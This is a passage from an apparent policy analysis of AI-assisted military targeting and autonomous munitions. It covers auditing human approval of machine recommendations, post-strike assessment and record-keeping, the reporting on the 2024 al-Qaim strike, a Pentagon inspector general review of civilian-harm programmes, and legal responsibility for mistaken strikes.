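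None of these experiments measured what people miss when a machine fails to flag something, such as the clinic that appears on no list. Nor did they test a tired team at the end of a night shift, or a captain who must contradict a general. A planner should therefore not use 8% or 67% in an estimate. The rates in the earlier warehouse example, where reviewers caught nine in ten false nominations when they had ten minutes and half when they had one, also remain assumptions. In real targeting, people who are uncertain and have nothing else to check will probably still tend to defer to the machine.

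A staff can measure its own rates with old cases whose true answers it knows. The last trial in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) is a useful model. The adviser always disagreed with the participant and was right half the time. Reviewers in a headquarters could first record their own answer and then see the software disagree, correctly in half the cases. Good reviewers would change their minds mainly when the software was right. Reviewers who always accepted the software's answer and those who never did would both score 50%.

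### Questions for an inspector

An inspector usually arrives afterwards and has to work from an actual approval. For an autonomous weapon, they should start with the central decision, normally the launch.

| Question | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| What did the approver see? | The target folder and the screen as they stood at that moment |
| How long did they have? | The time spent on this case, and the other work they were doing |
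| What could they check independently? | A source that did not depend on the recommendation, and a sign that someone used it |
| How often did they refuse? | Approvals, refusals, delays and withdrawn nominations, by type of target |
| Did refusal carry a cost? | What happened to the last few people who refused |

A complete target folder shows what information was available to the approver, who may have read only the label at the top. In the Kabul strike, the child was visible on the screen, but nobody noticed in time. A thin folder can understate what the approver knew, for example if a colleague who knew the district had just briefed them by telephone. The inspector can ask the approver which fact would have changed the decision and where it would have appeared. An approver who judged the case should be able to answer, though hindsight will make the answer better than it would have been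 at the time.

A long review time may only mean that the officer left the window open while away from the screen. A short review can be adequate for a tank in open country, especially if another team has already spent days on the target. Averages are particularly misleading. Nine approvals of 20 seconds and one of half an hour average more than three minutes, though none of them took close to that long. The inspector should look at the individual times for difficult cases and ask when the last new piece of evidence arrived.

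Staff can easily claim that a target was independently checked, even when a second database only copied the first or nobody opened the new imagery. An approver with no separate source may still have made a sound decision if specialists had properly done an independent check. The inspector has to trace at least one important fact back to its origin and ask whether a different result would have stopped the attack. At Minab, a recent image of the building could have passed that test, provided that someone looked at it without assuming the building was military.

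A low refusal rate may mean that the nominations were good or that nobody examined them. Suppose reviewers refuse 20 of 1,000 nominations, a rate of 2%, and never refuse a real target. If they caught three quarters of the false nominations, there were about 27, and about seven were approved. If they caught only one in ten, there were 200, and 180 were approved.

Planting known false nominations in the queue can help distinguish these cases. If reviewers catch 30 of 40 planted nominations, their true catch rate is probably between about 60% and 86%, assuming the planted nominations are as hard to spot as real mistakes. If they are easier to spot, the estimate will be too high.

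A high refusal rate can mean careful reviewers, bad software or plain distrust. Refusing a machine's answer can itself kill civilians. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that result. Refusals can also go uncounted when analysts quietly withdraw weak nominations before a board sees them.

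Officers who have never refused a nomination may sincerely report that refusing has no downside. The downside may be small and practical. If an approval takes one click and a refusal takes four minutes of typing, refusing 100 nominations adds nearly seven hours of work. Some of that extra work may be justified because a written reason helps the next reviewer, but the staff can balance it by requiring a reason for approvals too. Refusals should still carry some consequences, because a missile battery that reviewers wrongly reject as a target can shoot down an aircraft.

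The challenger whom Said recommended after Kabul makes doubts easier to raise, because objecting is that person's job. The inspector should still check whether anyone else on the team has objected since the challenger arrived. If the others now leave all objections to the challenger, an attack may get less scrutiny whenever the challenger is busy with another case.

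## Assessing the strike, keeping records and assigning responsibility

An inspector can question an approval properly only if somebody found out what the attack did and kept the evidence. NATO does this in the sixth phase of the targeting cycle, assessment. For the loitering munitions, assessment begins as soon as the first one dives, because the aircraft cross at 06:00 and the air component commander has to know by then whether the radars still work.

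### What the staff checks after an attack

Battle damage assessment estimates damage at the physical, functional and system levels. After a strike on a missile battery's radar, for example, assessors estimate what the warhead broke, whether the radar still works, and whether the battery can still threaten aircraft. A picture of a burning vehicle establishes only the physical damage. If the radar has stopped transmitting, its crew may have switched it off, and if another radar can guide the same missiles, the battery may be as dangerous as before.

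NATO also requires the operations staff to examine whether the munition, its fuze and the tactics worked as expected, and certified analysts to document the actual collateral damage. A loitering munition destroys itself when it attacks, so its last picture shows the target before impact, and another sensor has to capture the result. If the staff analyses the new images with the same recognition software that the munition used, it may record a decoy as a destroyed radar. The staff would then take a working radar off the target list and send aircraft past it.

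Assessment must also include a way of tracking civilian casualties, and NATO recommends considering data broken down by sex and age. Its targeting doctrine does not explain how to find the casualties. Video from above can show people in a field but not those inside a house or a lorry, and some of the injured die days later in hospital. A staff therefore needs information from hospitals, local authorities and families, and should distinguish "none seen on video" from "none found after inquiries" in its records.

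The operations and intelligence staffs then advise the commander whether to attack again, try something else or drop the target. NATO requires them to assess collateral damage again at this point. The first estimate is unreliable for a second attack, because neighbours may have run to the burning vehicle to help.

### Targets hit and objectives reached

Measures of performance show whether a force carried out its tasks properly, and measures of effectiveness show whether those tasks are achieving the objective. NATO warns that effectiveness is very difficult to judge at the tactical level. For example, a unit can count destroyed radars within minutes, but a headquarters may need days to confirm that aircraft can cross the area safely.

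Suppose the attacker has ten radars in the district, needs four to keep aircraft out, and brings in three replacements every night. A force that destroys three a day will have destroyed 21 after a week, but even if it hit every target it attacked, there will still be ten radars each morning. If software lets the force destroy up to six a day, the morning count falls to seven, then four, then three. Three radars are too few to keep aircraft out, so speed can achieve the objective when the force destroys radars faster than the attacker replaces them. But if the attacker starts sending cheap decoys, the number of hits may rise while the number of real radars stays the same. Destroying the bridge that the replacements cross might do more than any of these strikes, although it would add only one to the number of targets destroyed.

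Counting hits becomes more harmful when a force rewards them. Hehir describes military interfaces that set high quotas for hits and use point systems to give units more weapons and resources as a reward. She does not name the forces or systems. A unit in such a scheme has a reason to prefer targets that are easy to find and confirm, and little reason to report that it hit a decoy.

The results should also change the limits in the operation plan, so the staff need to record the cause of each failure and not just the number of misses. If a munition attacked a mobile crane, the staff can narrow the target description or exclude the places where cranes work. If the radars survived because they were parked in farmyards, the staff may want smaller exclusion zones, but whoever set the zones must approve the change. If two munitions began a dive and lost the radar behind trees, the test data for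 that terrain was probably too favourable, and the next harm estimate should use a higher error rate.

### What it takes to reconstruct an attack

NATO already calls it "imperative" to keep formal records of targeting decisions and the advice behind them, especially in phase 2, when the staff validates targets, and phase 4, when the commander approves them. It keeps target folders as operational records, and Annex II of the operation plan must set archiving requirements. In a footnote, NATO also asks for a record of software versions, but only for casualty estimates.

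Those rules leave out much of what an investigator would need after an AI-supported attack. NATO does not ask for the version or settings of the software that proposed the target, the software's original recommendation, or a copy of what the approver saw. The emphasis on records from phases 2 and 4 suits attacks on known objects, but an autonomous weapon selects its object in phase 5, and NATO does not emphasize the records from that phase.

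The table lists a minimum set of records. It is a proposal, with the radar mission as the example.

| Record | What it would establish in the radar mission |
|---|---|
| Software version | Whether the munition flew with the recognition model that the testers had examined |
| Settings | Whether the signal and the image had to match within ten seconds or five minutes |
| Inputs | Which signal and which picture the munition combined, and which map and no-strike data it carried |
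| Recommendation or match | What the software identified, how certain it was, and what the next most likely label was |
| The approver's screen | Whether the warning about a nearby farmhouse was visible or behind another window |
| Changes | Who altered a setting, label or limit, and who agreed to it |
| Times | Whether the recall order came before or after the dive began |

The staff has to save the inputs as they were when the software ran. If an analyst corrects a database entry the day after a strike, running the same software again will give a different answer and the original error will disappear. A language model can give different answers to the same question even when the version hasn't changed, so the staff also has to save the original answer. It should also keep the recommendations that reviewers rejected, since an investigator cannot otherwise tell whether they rejected any.

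Logged times from different systems can be compared only if their clocks agree. Suppose the operator's console logs a recall order at 05:12:10 and the munition logs the start of its dive at 05:12:14. If the two clocks could differ by ten seconds, investigators cannot tell whether the munition failed to respond to the order or had already begun to dive when it was sent.

Storage is a minor obstacle. Twelve munitions that each save one 200-kilobyte picture every second for two hours produce about 17 gigabytes. Getting the data back is harder, because the explosion destroys whatever is still on board. The munition could send the matched signal and picture before it dives, which would take a second or two. Someone outside the unit should hold a copy, because the people with the best access to the logs may also face the most serious consequences for what they record.

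### The strike in al-Qaim

In her article on AI warfare, Hehir writes that when asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon answered that it could not determine whether AI had been used. The original statement concerns only one strike. It comes from *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with *The Independent* published by the monitoring group Airwars.

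On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone killed three Americans at a base in Jordan. One strike hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student whose family said he was standing a few metres away. That month Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that the command had been using computer vision "to identify where there might be threats".

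When Airwars asked about al-Rawi's death, a military spokesperson said that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson added that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described. The two answers are consistent only if "no indication" means that the file does not mention AI, which is weak evidence that nobody used it. Airwars has read hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found that they do not examine the technology used to choose targets.

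It is therefore unproven that AI helped to select the car. Even if it did, the software may have been right about the car, and al-Rawi may have died because nobody saw him or because the weapon was too large. Each explanation would call for a different correction, and the public record does not show which is right.

The death toll is also uncertain. Airwars reports that the Pentagon admitted one civilian death in a review it released in summer 2025. Airwars' older incident file, *Civilian Casualties*, cites an earlier American report admitting two civilian deaths, without specifying whether they occurred in this strike or in one in Syria on the same day. Most sources told Airwars that al-Rawi and another named victim did not belong to an armed group, though one source listed both as martyrs of a militia brigade.

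Marking the use of AI is feasible. According to Airwars, the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already puts a standard disclosure on AI-generated intelligence products. A targeting staff would have to copy that disclosure into the target folder and from there into the file on any civilian harm.

### The inspector general's review

Someone also has to read the records and look for civilians missing from them. In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan for this work, with 11 objectives and 133 actions due by September 2025. The plan included a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, specialist staff in the commands and a shared database of incidents. The Pentagon's internal watchdog, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), reviewed the plan in a report dated 13 May.

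The review found real progress until February 2025, when seven objectives were mostly complete and four partly complete. That month senior officials proposed eliminating the centre or cutting it sharply. The defence secretary had announced no decision by April 2026, but much of the work stopped anyway:

- The centre lost large numbers of staff and leaders, and one combatant command had largely given up its specialists by March 2025.
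- The Army stopped funding the database, which was due to enter use on 1 October 2025 and would have supported three of the centre's nine legal purposes.
- The steering committee met seven times between December 2022 and December 2024 and, as of September 2025, had not met again.
- The Army halted its funding for instructors who train "red teams", people whose job is to challenge a plan and catch mistaken targets.

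No objective was fully complete by the deadline. Some of the problems predated the cuts. Fourteen parts of the department had struggled to hire qualified people, and the committee did not assign responsibility for individual actions until December 2024.

The DoD Office of Inspector General concluded that the department "may not comply" with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. At a hearing two days later, Representative Adam Smith told Army leaders that they were breaking the law, according to Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026). Army Secretary Dan Driscoll replied that some of the disruption came from restructuring. That could explain why people moved, but it does not readily explain an unfinished database. The inspector general also recommended writing a plan for complying with the law, and left that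 recommendation open after the Pentagon's policy chief rejected it. Just Security points out that the centre and the policy both remain in force, since only Congress can remove the requirements behind them.

Press reports give staffing numbers that the review does not. The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*, which relies on reporting by The Intercept, reports that the centre has nine staff, down from 40, and that Central Command has one person left working on civilian harm. The centre's former chief of harm assessments called the inspector general's report a "whitewash", saying it played down the damage, according to The Intercept (2026). He was among those who lost their jobs, so he has a personal stake as well as direct knowledge. Rose and Allam (2026) reported in *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* that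 when the department polled its top commanders about the cuts in 2025, all of them wanted to keep the programme. The Pentagon has since considered restoring part of it.

The inspector general's review describes a force that was losing its ability to find out whether its strikes had harmed civilians. It did not examine AI, and it does not show that the cuts caused any particular death. The Intercept also reports that, in the week the review appeared, the commander of the war in Iran said the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The unfunded database could have helped with that. A defence official told reporters that Maven offers a "better layer of protection" for civilians. Software may well warn staff about people near a target before an attack, but it cannot replace the people who speak to families afterwards.

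Official totals also depend on what the Pentagon chooses to count. It acknowledged that American operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, but that figure excludes everyone killed in its strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific (CBS News, *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*, 2026).

### Who can be held responsible

NATO's doctrine places responsibility for following the law of armed conflict on "all levels, including governmental level". But criminal courts, civil courts and states apply different tests, most of which depend on what a person knew or intended. The table gives the main ways of assigning responsibility in simplified form.

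| Who | Possible basis | State of mind required | Difficulty with an autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | War crime of attacking civilians | Intent; some courts have accepted recklessness | The operator may not know which object the munition will choose |
| Approving commander, for the order | The same crime, or launching a clearly excessive attack | Intent, or knowledge that the harm would be clearly excessive | The commander knows a probability, not a victim |
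| Approving commander, for subordinates | Failure to prevent or punish their crimes | Knew, or should have known | A person must have committed a crime, and a munition cannot |
| Planner | Helping someone else to commit a crime | Knowledge; under some rules, the purpose of helping | Planning a lawful mission is not a crime |
| Developer | Helping to commit a crime, or a civil claim for a defective product | As for the planner; for civil claims, negligence or no fault at all | Courts may protect a supplier that built what the government ordered |
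| State | A breach of international law by its forces | No general requirement; it depends on the rule | Somebody has to show a breach |

The "should have known" test comes from the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined. Other tribunals have asked whether the commander had "reason to know", which is somewhat harder to prove. National military law can also punish negligence, so an officer who skipped a required check may face discipline without having committed a war crime.

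The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument for a responsibility gap in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argues that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. In his view, programmers cannot predict the actions of a sufficiently autonomous weapon, commanders do not control those actions, and punishing a machine is meaningless. Nobody can then fairly be blamed, so he concludes that using such weapons would be wrong. He had in mind machines far more autonomous than a munition that searches for two models of radar.

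One argument is that a commander who launches a weapon without being able to predict its behaviour is to blame for launching it. This is persuasive, but people often mislabel it "command responsibility", which in law means liability for the crimes of subordinates. If no subordinate committed a crime, the commander can be liable only for the order to launch. The other argument is that the state is responsible for everything its armed forces do. Additional Protocol I requires a state that breaks the law to pay compensation where the case demands it, and a claimant does not have to identify a guilty officer. But few victims have access to a court that will hear such a claim, and the state they accuse usually holds the logs they would need as evidence.

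### When everyone acted reasonably

Suppose the munitions take off on a clear night. Their developer tested the software on more than 3,000 civilian vehicles without a wrong match and gave the results to the staff. The planners excluded the town and every farmhouse. The commander weighed the expected harm, including harm from mistakes, and judged that the crossing justified it. At 04:35 a lorry carrying a well-drilling rig drives past a field where a real radar is transmitting. A munition combines the radar's signal with the image of the rig and dives. The operator is busy with another munition and has no time to stop it, and two workers die.

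The operator and planners did not intend anything unlawful or overlook anything obvious. The commander knew that a wrong match was possible, but criminal law punishes people for taking unjustified risks, and this risk was justified. Nor can the commander be held responsible for a subordinate's crime, because no subordinate committed one. The workers' families might sue the developer if a careful tester would have included drilling rigs in the tests. The state is responsible for the attack, but Article 57 requires only feasible precautions, so the state may not have breached it. Under either reply, no one in this case is legally at fault.

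That result does not prove Sparrow right, because a human gunner who made the same reasonable mistake in the dark would leave the families in the same position. It has always been possible for civilians to die in an attack without anyone having broken the law of armed conflict. But a fault in recognition software is present in every copy and will recur wherever there are drilling rigs, whereas a gunner's mistake may be confined to one night.

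Each person's conduct can also look reasonable only because they relied on someone else. If the developer assumed the unit would test local vehicles, and the unit assumed the developer already had, nobody tested the rig. The developer and the unit can each blame the other, but both the contract and the mission were the state's own, so it can't shift the blame to either. NATO judges those who carry out an attack by the facts they had and "those that they should reasonably have obtained". If that standard were applied to the force as a whole, the missing test would be a failure of precaution. State responsibility therefore fits this version of the case better than any charge against an individual.

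If the assessment identified the rig and the staff attacked again the following night with the same software and settings, the commander would be taking a known risk, and a charge of recklessness would be much easier to support. If nobody identified the wreck, or nobody kept the matched image, the second attack would look like another reasonable mistake, and so could later ones for as long as the force kept poor records.

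States can compensate families without waiting for proof of fault. The Pentagon sent al-Rawi's family a letter of condolence in January 2025, but his brother told Airwars that they had received no payment from the US military. An automatic payment for every civilian whom an autonomous weapon kills by mistake would spare families from having to prove what the software did. A rich state could treat these payments as a running cost, which is a reason to keep investigating after paying. The family would then have some compensation while investigators decide whether the same munition should be used again.
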